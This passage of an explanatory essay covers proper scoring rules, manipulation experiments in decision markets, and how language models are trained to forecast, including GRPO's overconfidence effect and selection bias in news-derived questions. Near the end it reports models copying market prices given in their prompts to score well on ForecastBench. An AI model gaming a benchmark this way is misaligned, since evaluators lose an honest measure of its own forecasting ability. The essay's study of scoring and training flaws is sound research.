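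SCORE also paid out the survey money in a way that weakened the guarantee. In the opening round, when people forecast replication rates for whole fields, Gordon and colleagues paid $80 to each of the top six forecasters by surrogate score, $40 to each of the next six and $20 to each of the next 12. Prizes based on rank can reward exaggeration even when the underlying score is proper, and the extra noise in surrogate scores makes the ranking depend more on luck.

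### Spot checks without peer comparison

An organiser who can check some of the answers can simply score the forecasts she checks and pay a flat fee for the rest. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared this with a mixed scheme, in which people whose answers aren't checked earn more for agreeing with their peers. They proved that, for a large class of peer-comparison methods, the mixed scheme needs at least as many checks as the simpler one, even though it uses more information.

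Their main example is students grading one another's essays. Suppose a student would give up 1 point to avoid reading an essay carefully. If a teaching assistant also grades that essay, reading it carefully raises the student's expected reward by 10 points over judging it by its length. If the reward for unchecked essays is fixed, the student should read carefully whenever the assistant checks more than 10% of the essays.

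Now suppose the students earn points for agreement on the unchecked essays, and all her classmates judge by length. If careful reading would cost her 4 points on each unchecked essay, because she would agree with them less often, it is worthwhile only if

10r - 4(1 - r) > 1,

where r is the fraction of essays checked. The assistant now has to check about 36% of them. The reward for agreement works against the checks, because it pays her to copy her classmates' shortcut.

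A teacher could instead try to make careful reading pay all the students better than judging by length, in the hope that they would settle on it. Gao and colleagues show that guaranteeing this higher pay also takes at least as many checks as the flat-fee scheme. Their proof applies when judging by length would be stable without checks, and would pay everyone better than honest grading even if careful reading took no effort. Under fairly mild assumptions, they verified that these conditions hold for all the peer-comparison methods they knew of that could work without detailed knowledge of the graders' information. The flat-fee scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because each student does best to read carefully whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues had already used such a system in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well.

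The proof predates surrogate scoring and doesn't mention it, but the plausible-sounding claims show that surrogate scoring has the same weakness. Where every claim has a real chance of replication, the result supports the approach of Holzmeister and colleagues, who paid only for replicated studies and weighted the payouts.

SCORE had a harder problem because many of its claims had almost no chance of being tested in a replication. A flat fee gives forecasters no reason to think about those claims. Surrogate scoring does give them a reason, provided that the other forecasters are thinking about the claims too. It also allows payment before the replication results arrive. SCORE collected most of its forecasts by mid-2020 and published its main replication results in 2026.

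### Manipulation in the laboratory

The decision market and SCORE both measured how accurate people were under the payments they received. Neither tests the theory about incentives, because neither had a comparison group with a stronger reason to lie. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk that varied participants' reason to lie.

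Participants traded in two markets, one for each of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and the participants knew which. A computer played the decision maker, which had to try to draw a black ball and could see only the prices. Depending on the group, the computer drew from both urns, picked an urn by coin flip, always picked the urn with the higher price, or picked that urn with a probability that rose with the price difference. It voided the market for any urn it didn't draw from. Nearly half of the potential participants failed a test on the rules and couldn't take part. The software showed those who passed how much they could expect to earn in each market.

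In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone. When they could profit by lying, the combined error in the two prices was about 33 percentage points if the computer drew from both urns, and nearly 6 points higher if the prices influenced which urn it chose. The difference disappeared when they couldn't profit by lying. This is direct evidence that some people make the better urn look worse, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. The worse urn ended up with the higher price 21.8% of the time when the computer always followed the prices, and 17.4% of the time when it drew from both urns and nobody had a reason to lie, so most of the wrong prices came from ordinary mistakes.

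Choosing partly at random didn't reduce the lying. The worse urn had the higher price 21.5% of the time under that rule, almost the same as when the computer always followed the prices. The random choice also made the decisions much worse, because the computer picked the wrong urn 40.2% of the time, compared with 21.8% when it always followed the prices.

Teschner and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory, but their random rule was only half of the remedy. They describe no weighting of payouts by the inverse of an urn's chance of being picked, and Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees honesty only with those weights. The computer's rule was also far more random than necessary. Their results imply that it picked the higher-priced urn only about two thirds of the time, whereas the theory would allow 99%. The experiment shows that random choice alone can worsen decisions without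 solving the problem, but it did not test the full remedy.

The second experiment put 186 people into pairs, so that a partner could correct a false price. The computer either flipped a coin or always followed the prices. This time, the prices were no less accurate when it followed them, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The theory gives some reason to expect less manipulation, since setting a false price is risky if somebody else may trade afterwards. But the experiment was too small to show that manipulation had disappeared. The estimated effect on the error was -0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so an increase of 6 points, as in the first experiment, is well within the margin of error. The participants also had only eight rounds in which to learn to manipulate the prices, and earned about $2.40 on average. Professional traders with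 more money at stake might learn to do so.

Even rare manipulation could make a decision market less useful if the people relying on it expect to be misled. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers could base their decisions on market prices. The managers underused the prices when the market had manipulators, and suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

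## How models are trained on questions that resolve later

Researchers also use proper scoring rules to train language models to forecast. After each forecast, software uses the score to adjust the model's parameters rather than to calculate a payment. The parameters are the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, and this adjustment makes higher-scoring forecasts more likely.

### The training loop

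The questions usually come from the recent past. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), they concern events that happened after the model's original training data ended, so the model can't have picked up the answers there. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question and news published up to a cutoff date.
2. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.
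3. Software scores the probability against the answer, which a separate language model has found in news from after the cutoff.
4. The software adjusts the forecasting model's parameters.

One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before March 1, 2026. The model's prompt contains only articles published by January 15.

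The answer to a single question is a poor guide to the right probability. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The right forecast is 1/6, but 1 scores better if the die shows a six, and 0 scores better if it doesn't. A forecast of 1/6 has the highest average score only over many rolls. Similarly, a strictly proper rule trains a model toward the share of yes answers among questions with the same information, but it needs many similar questions.

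### Learning only from questions that resolve

Let x stand for everything in the prompt, q(x) for the true probability of yes given x, p(x) for the model's forecast and r(x) for the resolution probability. If resolution doesn't depend on the answer once we know x, the average quadratic loss on the resolved questions is proportional to the average, over all questions, of

r(x) [q(x)(1 - q(x)) + (p(x) - q(x))^2].

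The term in brackets is the loss we would average if every question resolved, so leaving out the unresolved questions weights each question by r(x). A model that could fit every x separately would still learn q(x) wherever r(x) is above zero. Where r(x) is zero, every forecast gives the same loss.

Real models use the same parameters for all questions, so a change that improves one kind of forecast can worsen another. Suppose half the questions are about football matches and half are about court cases. The model's forecasts are 10 percentage points too low for the matches and 10 points too high for the court cases, and training can only raise or lower all of them together. If every question resolved, it would be best to leave the forecasts unchanged. If 90% of the match questions resolve but only 10% of the court questions do, the best change for the resolved questions is to raise every forecast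 by 8 points. That leaves the match forecasts 2 points too low and the court forecasts 18 points too high.

A developer who checked only resolved questions would think training had worked. The average of (p - q)^2 falls from 0.01 to 0.0036 on those questions but rises to 0.0164 over all questions. Weighting each loss by 1/r(x) would fix this if the developer knew r(x) and it was never zero. A larger model could learn to correct the two kinds of forecast separately, but it would still get nine times as many examples of matches as of the other kind.

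### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of these projects use a version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for mathematics problems. The model produces a group of forecasts for the same question, typically between 4 and 16, and software scores each one. A forecast's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes the model more likely to write the text that led to forecasts with positive advantages, and less likely to write the text that led to forecasts with negative advantages.

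Suppose a question has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and the model produces two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, they score -0.09 and -0.04 if the answer is yes, so 0.8 has an advantage of 0.025. If the answer is no, they score -0.49 and -0.64, so 0.8 has an advantage of -0.075. Its average advantage is

0.7 × 0.025 - 0.3 × 0.075 = -0.005,

so training makes 0.8 less likely and 0.7 more likely, as it should.

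This average is small compared with the noise. The answer is yes seven times out of ten, and the update then makes 0.8 *more* likely. It takes about 340 such questions for the average advantage to reach two standard errors from zero. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise and the scarcity of similar events among the main difficulties of training forecasters.

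For a group of G forecasts, subtracting the group average multiplies the expected update by 1 - 1/G without changing its direction, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET*.

### How dividing by the spread undoes properness

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores to keep the updates similar in size from one question to the next.

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.025 if the answer is yes and 0.075 if it is no. Dividing by it makes the advantage of 0.8 equal to 1 for yes and -1 for no. The average advantage is 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4, so training now favors 0.8 over the correct 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, the higher forecast lost three times as much on a no as it gained on a yes, and the division removed that difference.

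The same thing happens in larger groups if the forecasts are close together. Suppose they average p, and one of them is p + e, where e is small. Its advantage before the division is about 2(1 - p)e if the answer is yes and -2pe if it is no. The average is

2q(1 - p)e - 2(1 - q)pe = 2(q - p)e,

so forecasts move toward q and stop there. Now let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2(1 - p)s after a yes and 2ps after a no. Dividing by these leaves e/s for yes and -e/s for no, and the average becomes

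q(e/s) - (1 - q)(e/s) = (2q - 1)e/s.

The expression no longer contains the current forecast p, so the forecasts do not stop at q. They rise toward 1 if q is above one half and fall toward 0 if it is below. The logarithmic rule has the same problem, because the division cancels its slopes too. With either rule, forecasts move as they would under the linear rule -|p - y|, whose expected score also changes with p at the rate 2q - 1.

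We can also describe the division as a change of target. Ye and colleagues show that, in a large group, it effectively divides the true probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome. For a yes/no question with true probability q and forecasts close to p, the odds of the new target are the odds of q times the odds of p. If q is 0.7 and the forecasts are already at 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target moves to about 0.93. The roofer's unequal response rates distorted his best report in the same way, except that here the distortion grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

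This argument applies to forecasts that have already clustered. If a group's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their scores vary by the same amount whether the answer is yes or no, so the division does little harm. A model may therefore improve early in training and become overconfident later. Ye and colleagues show that when a question has more than two possible outcomes, the division can also make forecasts less extreme or shift probability from one outcome to another.

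Other common training steps can also change which forecast is optimal. Many developers penalise a model for straying from its original behavior. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* leaves out this penalty because it trades forecast quality against staying close to the original model. Developers also often cap the logarithmic score so that a confident mistake can't produce an infinite loss. With a floor of 0.001 on the probability, a model does best to report zero for an outcome whose true chance is 0.0005. This distortion hardly matters in practice, whereas the division can affect almost every forecast.

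### Testing the argument

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested the division in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own random probability of yes. A very simple model was trained with the logarithmic score to give forecasts between 0.01 and 0.99. With the division, its forecasts went to 0.01 for every category whose probability was below one half and to 0.99 for every category whose probability was above. Without the division, they settled close to the true probabilities.

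The *expected calibration error* was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. To compute this error, researchers sort forecasts into bins, often ten, and average the gap between each bin's mean forecast and its share of yes answers. In theory, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, forecasts that all go to 0.01 or 0.99 should give an error of about 0.24, close to the measured 0.239. The model picked the more likely answer equally often in both cases, because the division pushed forecasts away from one half without moving them across it.

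Bereket and Leskovec found similar behavior in a real language model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained to predict the results of gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.292 when training divided by the spread and 0.036 when it didn't, while its accuracy was 67% and 68%, respectively. Two other training methods that don't divide by the spread also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

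On questions about world events, forecasts have drifted only partway to the extremes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on questions from the betting site Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme. These shares don't measure error directly, because some events are almost certain, but a forecast of exactly 0 for a merely unlikely event is clearly a mistake.

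Without the division, some of the model's reasoning switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues penalized this and trained on a larger set of questions, which made both the gibberish and the extreme forecasts less common than in the worst runs.

*ALPHABET* contains the most careful comparison on real events. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, a model that searches a news archive before it forecasts, with and without the division. They did this with both the quadratic and the logarithmic score, and measured the results on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

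| Score used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 in the main comparison, so training with the division seems to have made its probabilities worse. Unusable answers, which get the worst possible score, account for roughly half of the gap in the first row. The run with the division had 121 of them out of 3,188, and the run without it had 3. They don't explain the gap in the second row, where there were 10 with the division and 13 without. On the forecasts that were usable in both runs, removing the division significantly improved the scores but had no significant effect on how often the option rated most likely was right.

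The problem was overconfidence, as the argument implies, though the forecasts hadn't reached 0 and 1. A model that always put 100% on one option and was right half the time would have a Brier score of 1. These runs also lasted only 39 training steps.

Levy got a result that doesn't follow from the argument. He trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions, and they consistently ended up predicting 50% for every question. He attributed this to the noise in single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, he wrote that he regretted keeping the division and thought it had weakened these results. But drift toward 0 or 1 can't fully explain why a model would always predict 50%.

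### What the training has achieved

Developers have trained models of many sizes without the division, and the models' Brier scores have generally improved. The calibration errors in the table use the definition above. The AlphaBet scores are sums over all the options, so they aren't comparable with the other rows.

| Model | Test questions | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
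|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, quadratic score | 965 generated from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| AlphaBet (GLM-4.5-Air) | 230 events from Polymarket | 0.731 → 0.626 | – |
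| AlphaBet (GLM-4.5-Air) | 343 from FutureX | 0.612 → 0.528 | – |

The first row comes from Turtel and colleagues' work with Polymarket. They trained the model on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 generated ones, showing it each question once, in date order. The training method, ReMax, subtracts a baseline from the scores but doesn't divide by their spread. The final forecast combined seven attempts, and combining attempts can lower the Brier score by itself. A version trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199.

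OpenAI's o1, a much larger model that was then among the best, scored 0.202 on the same questions. The market prices scored 0.151, far better than any of the models. But in a simulation with one bet on every question, the trained model made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, so its forecasts seem to contain some information that those prices lacked.

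The Qwen3-32B results are from *Future-as-Label*, which used only 5,120 training questions and the logarithmic score. Before this training, the model did little better than always answering 50%, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. Afterwards it beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size and scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions and 0.226 on the generated ones. The median of seven forecasts from the model before this training scored 0.239 and 0.248, so repeated sampling can't explain the improvement.

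AlphaBet also learns what to look up. Ye and colleagues took its questions from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of past events with a news archive that shows only what was available on a chosen date. The model forecasts each event on several dates, and every forecast is scored against the eventual answer. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Tasks from the same event share an answer, so together they provide less information than 3,965 separate events would, but each date still has its own correct probability given the news so far. A model trained on one date per event scored 0.668 on the Polymarket test, compared with 0.626 for the full version.

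The full version came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, which scored 0.624 on the Polymarket events and 0.497 on FutureX, a separate forecasting test. But the full version was still clearly worse than the crowd's forecasts, where those were available.

These projects all trained models on events that were already over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions that had not yet resolved. Every evening, the system collected 500 yes/no questions due to resolve the next day, and the models searched the web and made forecasts. The answers could not leak into the prompts because nobody knew them yet. The following evening, the system looked up the answers, computed the quadratic scores and updated the models.

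Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. However, the models could find betting odds on the web, and the researchers leave open how much those odds affected what the models learned.

The system also failed to find an answer for an average of 35.65% of the questions over the five days measured. Some websites were slow to publish results, and some events were postponed or canceled. The system discarded those questions permanently, even if the answer appeared a day later. As with annulled questions, this does not harm a flexible model if yes and no answers are equally likely to be missing, given the information the model had. But if websites take longer to report that an event didn't happen than to report that it did,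 too many of the discarded questions will have the answer no, and the model will learn to forecast probabilities that are too high.

### Accuracy and calibration

A lower Brier score can mean that a model's probabilities have become better calibrated or that it has become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the GPT-OSS-120B test, 28.5% of the answers were yes. A forecaster who gave 28.5% for every question would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.204, but the forecasts wouldn't show which events were more likely.

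The evidence for better calibration is strong in the projects that measured it. Squaring the calibration error gives a rough minimum for how much poor calibration adds to the Brier score. For Qwen3-32B on the Metaculus questions, this minimum fell from about 0.047 to 0.011, and that drop is about half of the total improvement of 0.068. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the minimum fell by only 0.004, out of a total improvement of 0.025. Better calibration seems to explain much of the improvement for Qwen3-32B and perhaps little of it for the 14-billion-parameter model.

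Where researchers have measured the two separately, training has improved calibration more than the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with each of five strictly proper rules. AUC, which measures that ability, rose from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751, while calibration error fell by about half or more under four of the rules.

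The fifth rule, Beta(8,8), reduced the calibration error only from 0.110 to 0.095. It is strictly proper, but it penalizes a small misreport at 0.5 about 1,300 times as heavily as one at 0.1. Most of the events in the data didn't happen, so many of the forecasts that needed correcting were probably in the range where this rule hardly penalizes mistakes. The best rules performed similarly, with the quadratic rule giving the best Brier score and AUC and the logarithmic rule the best calibration. Most of the comparison used a single training run per rule, and repeat runs showed that small differences in overall performance could be due to chance.

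A developer could also improve calibration without retraining, by fitting a formula that adjusts the model's stated probabilities. If the model's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time, the formula changes 90% to 75%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a comparison of this method with proper-score training, using the same data, model and amount of computing. Until someone does this, we won't know how much of the gain in calibration required the more compute-intensive training.

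Such a formula couldn't have produced all of the gains, though. If it always converts higher probabilities to higher adjusted ones, the forecasts stay in the same order, so it can't raise the AUC or change which option a model rates as most likely. On the Polymarket events, the option AlphaBet rated as most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training, so the model had improved at more than calibration.

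To find the source of that improvement, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model had found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Training therefore helped more with using evidence than with finding it. The trained model also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so part of its advantage came from starting with more sensible probabilities.

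### Training without waiting for the answer

Levy trained models on market prices to avoid the noise in single outcomes. He first tested the idea on arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Some models learned from the correct answer. To mimic forecasting an event, others learned from a random yes or no, with the chance of a yes set by the correct answer, so an answer of 60 gave a 60% chance. After 512 problems, the models trained on correct answers were right about 75% of the time, and those trained on random outcomes about 65%. A model trained only to format its answers properly did about as well as the models trained on random outcomes.

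Levy then used the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions in place of answers. After training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when both had the same short news summaries, but the test didn't measure how well either model predicted events. Because the method needs only a price, it works on questions that haven't resolved or never will. But like proxy scoring, it depends on the substitute being right on average, and a model trained this way will learn the market's mistakes.

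Another option is to score the reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, and that answers arrive late. It discusses rubrics, lists of criteria for good research, as a source of quicker feedback. A rubric that scores only which sources a model consulted doesn't change the best probability to report given those sources, because it adds the same amount to the score whatever the model reports. A rubric that rewards decisive conclusions does change it, so the combined score is no longer proper.

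## Which questions enter training sets and which never do

Scoring rewards honest forecasts only if every question has some chance of resolving and that chance does not depend on the answer, given what the forecaster knows. Developers of forecasting models mostly look for questions that are easy to write and resolve. The news supplies many of these, but they are not a random sample of the questions people want to ask.

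### From news articles to training questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned 248,321 news articles into 52,183 training questions. The articles were published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including Forbes and the Hindustan Times. One language model read each article and wrote up to three questions that somebody could have asked beforehand, each with a short answer from the article. A second model filtered and edited the questions. One sample question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025.

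| Step | Questions left | Can survival depend on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Write questions from each article | 744,963 | Yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened |
| Keep those the article clearly answers | 295,274 | Yes, because disputed outcomes drop out |
| Keep the best one per article | 157,260 | Possibly, because a clear answer counts in a question's favor |
| Remove hints of the answer | 150,500 | Yes, because a name in the question can no longer be the answer |
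| Remove numerical answers | 62,279 | Hardly, because this depends on the kind of question |
| Keep those that resolved from 2024 on | 52,183 | Only if the answer affects the date |

The first step probably distorts forecasts the most. Suppose a parliament is about to vote on a new prime minister. The favorite has a 60% chance of winning, her rival has a 10% chance, and there is a 30% chance that the vote is postponed. If it is postponed, no article names a new prime minister, so the question is unlikely to enter the training set. Among similar questions that do enter, the favorite wins six times out of seven. The model therefore learns to give her an 86% chance, when the correct forecast before the vote is 60%.

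Removing hints can itself give away answers. More than 40% of the questions that reached this step contained their own answer. The second model rewrote most of them, and a text search then discarded any that still contained the answer. When a question about a tennis final names the defending champion, her name has to be removed only if she won. A model could learn from this that any player a question names will lose. Removing all the players' names, whoever won, would avoid the problem.

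Even so, the filters helped. Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on three versions of the data. It became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, improved with 30,000 questions that had the hints removed, and improved more with only 10,000 fully filtered questions. The answers also seem to be mostly right, since another model that could read the source articles agreed with 95% of them.

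Late reporting is harder to filter out. A newspaper may mention in June something that happened in March, and a question written from that article will present it as new. For their test questions, Chandak and colleagues had a model search the web for the date each event happened, and they kept only the 64% that fell within the test period. They skipped this check for the training set because of its cost. They let the model read only articles published at least a month before the stated date, but that doesn't help if the event happened three months before it.

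Removing numerical answers cut the set by more than half. This shouldn't bias the remaining forecasts much, but it means the model isn't trained to forecast prices or vote counts. Nearly 45% of the answers are people's names, and another 20% are places.

The training set cost only about $2,200, or 4 cents a question, because newspapers had already paid to find the answers.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

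Paleka and colleagues found test questions that could only have resolved early in one direction. They describe a similar problem with questions written from old news. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, an investor might have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But newspapers seldom write about a company that no longer exists, so a dataset built from later articles will contain few questions about it, and a model that uses the dataset will be trained on too few failures.

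Hindsight also affects how people and models word questions. One dataset built from daily news asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this a subjective judgment. They also found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes/no questions right. Developers can add near-copies of each question with the opposite answer to balance the yes and no answers, but the questions remain just as specific.

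Information from later dates can also reach the model directly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes leaks through what a model reads from leaks through its training data. Paleka and colleagues found examples of the first kind in ordinary search engines. They searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, limiting results to January through September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

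Even if every page were dated correctly, search results could still reveal later events, because search engines rank old pages using newer data. For example, a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 ranked articles about U.S. politics highly, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Leaks through training data are harder to demonstrate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When researchers wrote in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the date. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only events from after a model's release, because the release date is a firmer limit than the stated cutoff.

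*Forecast-Dojo* replaces the live web with a fixed archive of 18.8 million news articles to keep models from reading about the outcomes they are forecasting. Each article gets a date from its metadata or, if it has none, from the day a crawler collected it. When a model forecasts an event as of a given day, the search tool discards every later article before it ranks the rest. The ranking software dates from 2025, so it can't have learned from the test events, which all took place between March and May 2026. Training events had to begin and end before March 2026.

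In tests of 12 models, access to the archive improved every model's Brier score. With the archive, the average score also improved from 0.670 in the first third of each event to 0.606 in the last third, while without it scores stayed flat. We would expect this pattern if the models were using the dated news rather than recalling the outcomes.

However, one of *Forecast-Dojo*'s filters depends on the answer. To avoid trivial questions, it drops events where the betting market already gave a probability near 100% to the outcome that occurred. If the market gives each of 100 events a 97% chance and 97 of them happen, the filter would remove those 97 and keep the three upsets. A model trained on the remainder would learn to bet against every strong favorite. Dropping all 100 events because of their high market probability, whatever happened later, would remove the trivial questions without this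 bias.

### Scoring a question while it is still open

A developer can avoid hindsight altogether by asking only about the future, but then has to wait for the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that includes many questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In its original design, software scored forecasts on open questions every night by their squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the day before. When a question resolved, a score against the real answer replaced the provisional one. Karger and colleagues argued that the crowd's forecast is a good stand-in for the answer because it tends to approach the truth as the resolution date nears.

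To see what this rewards, let m be the later market price and p the report. A forecaster who receives -(p - m)^2 expects

-(p - E[m])^2 - Var(m),

where E[m] is the price she expects, given everything she knows. She can't affect the second term, so her best report is E[m]. Honesty is optimal only if E[m] equals q, her own probability of yes. In other words, the price must be an unbiased estimate of the outcome given her information.

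That holds if traders know everything she knows and use it correctly. Suppose she thinks a merger has a 0.7 chance, the market price is also 0.7, and tomorrow's news is equally likely to move the price to 0.9 or 0.5. The average of those two prices is 0.7, so she should report 0.7.

It fails if she knows something that the traders don't. Suppose the price is 0.4, but she has read a court filing that everyone else has overlooked, and she believes the chance is 0.7. Traders have a one in three chance of noticing the filing before her forecast is scored, which would raise the price to 0.7. Otherwise it will stay at 0.4. She expects a price of 0.5, so she should report 0.5. If the organiser will score her tomorrow, before anyone could notice the filing, she should report 0.4 and not mention the filing.

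Predictable mistakes in the price have the same effect. If traders usually pay 8 cents for bets on events with a 5% chance, the best report for such an event is 8%.

For most forecasters, the market price is probably close to the best estimate they could make. In *Forecast-Dojo*'s tests, the market scored 0.498 (lower is better), ahead of all 12 models, the best of which scored 0.546. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse on resolved market questions than the market price on the day their forecasts were due.

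Scoring against the price does the most harm to forecasters who know more than the market's traders. ForecastBench's human experts are "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. On 57 market questions that later resolved, their median forecast beat the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100. With so few questions, that lead could be partly luck. But if they had been scored against the price on the day after they submitted their forecasts, they would have ranked below anyone who had copied the price.

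ForecastBench's provisional scores mattered to anyone who wanted to lead the table that week, but not to a forecaster who cared only about the final result. They would also matter to a developer who trained a model on them. If the score weights the price and the outcome equally, the forecaster who read the court filing should report 0.6, halfway between the price she expects and her own belief.

Some models copied the market price given in their prompts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's main table now measures each forecast on a resolved market question against the market's own score, so copying the price on the due date gives no advantage. On the benchmark's scale, where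 always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

Provisional scores also make averages hard to compare. Suppose a forecaster and the crowd both assign a probability of 50% to a question. Her squared error is zero while the question is open and 0.25 once it resolves, so her average looks better when more of her questions are still open.

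### Questions with no chance of resolving

Some questions never enter a training set with an answer because the answer is too far in the future, like sea level in 2150, impossible to observe, or too expensive to find.

For these questions r is zero, so training gives the model no direct signal about them. Suppose two models give the same forecasts for every question that resolves, but one puts the chance of a two-meter rise in sea level by 2150 at 5% and the other puts it at 60%. They get the same training score. The quality of either forecast depends on generalisation, meaning how well what the model learned from other questions carries over to this one.

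A later market price can't substitute for a missing resolution either, because traders in a market that will never resolve can only bet on what other traders will pay.

Researchers can measure generalisation only between questions that resolve. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model whose skill carried over to new sources, though not equally well to all of them. On 302 questions from five news outlets that had supplied none of its training questions, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It had the highest accuracy of the models they compared on 86 questions from the FutureX benchmark. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it beat several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but not GPT-OSS-120B.

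Changing the form of the question made more difference. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a model on 20,000 questions with free-form answers and another on 20,000 yes/no questions. They scored free-form forecasts on a scale where higher is better and a forecaster who claims no confidence gets zero. The untrained model scored -0.009. Training on free-form questions raised this to 0.086, but training on yes/no questions raised it only to 0.004. Free-form training alone didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus either. If training transfers this poorly between two ways of asking about current events, it may well transfer poorly to questions about the year 2150.

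The evidence on how accuracy changes over time covers only short periods. Every model that Chandak and colleagues tested became gradually less accurate on events from May to August 2025, as the events moved further beyond its training data. The trained models stayed more accurate than their untrained versions throughout. But the models could read news published until a month before each question's answer, so this didn't test forecasting far ahead.

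ForecastBench asks some questions with horizons of up to ten years. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so nothing more than two years ahead had come due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had pointed out in April that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

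Chandak and colleagues checked whether longer-term forecasts, about events up to 2028, were consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. According to the paper's detailed results, training reduced violations by 15% on a measure based on how much a trader could win by exploiting them, and by 4% on a second measure, though the main text gives 44% and 19%. But on the check involving opposites, violations rose by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second.

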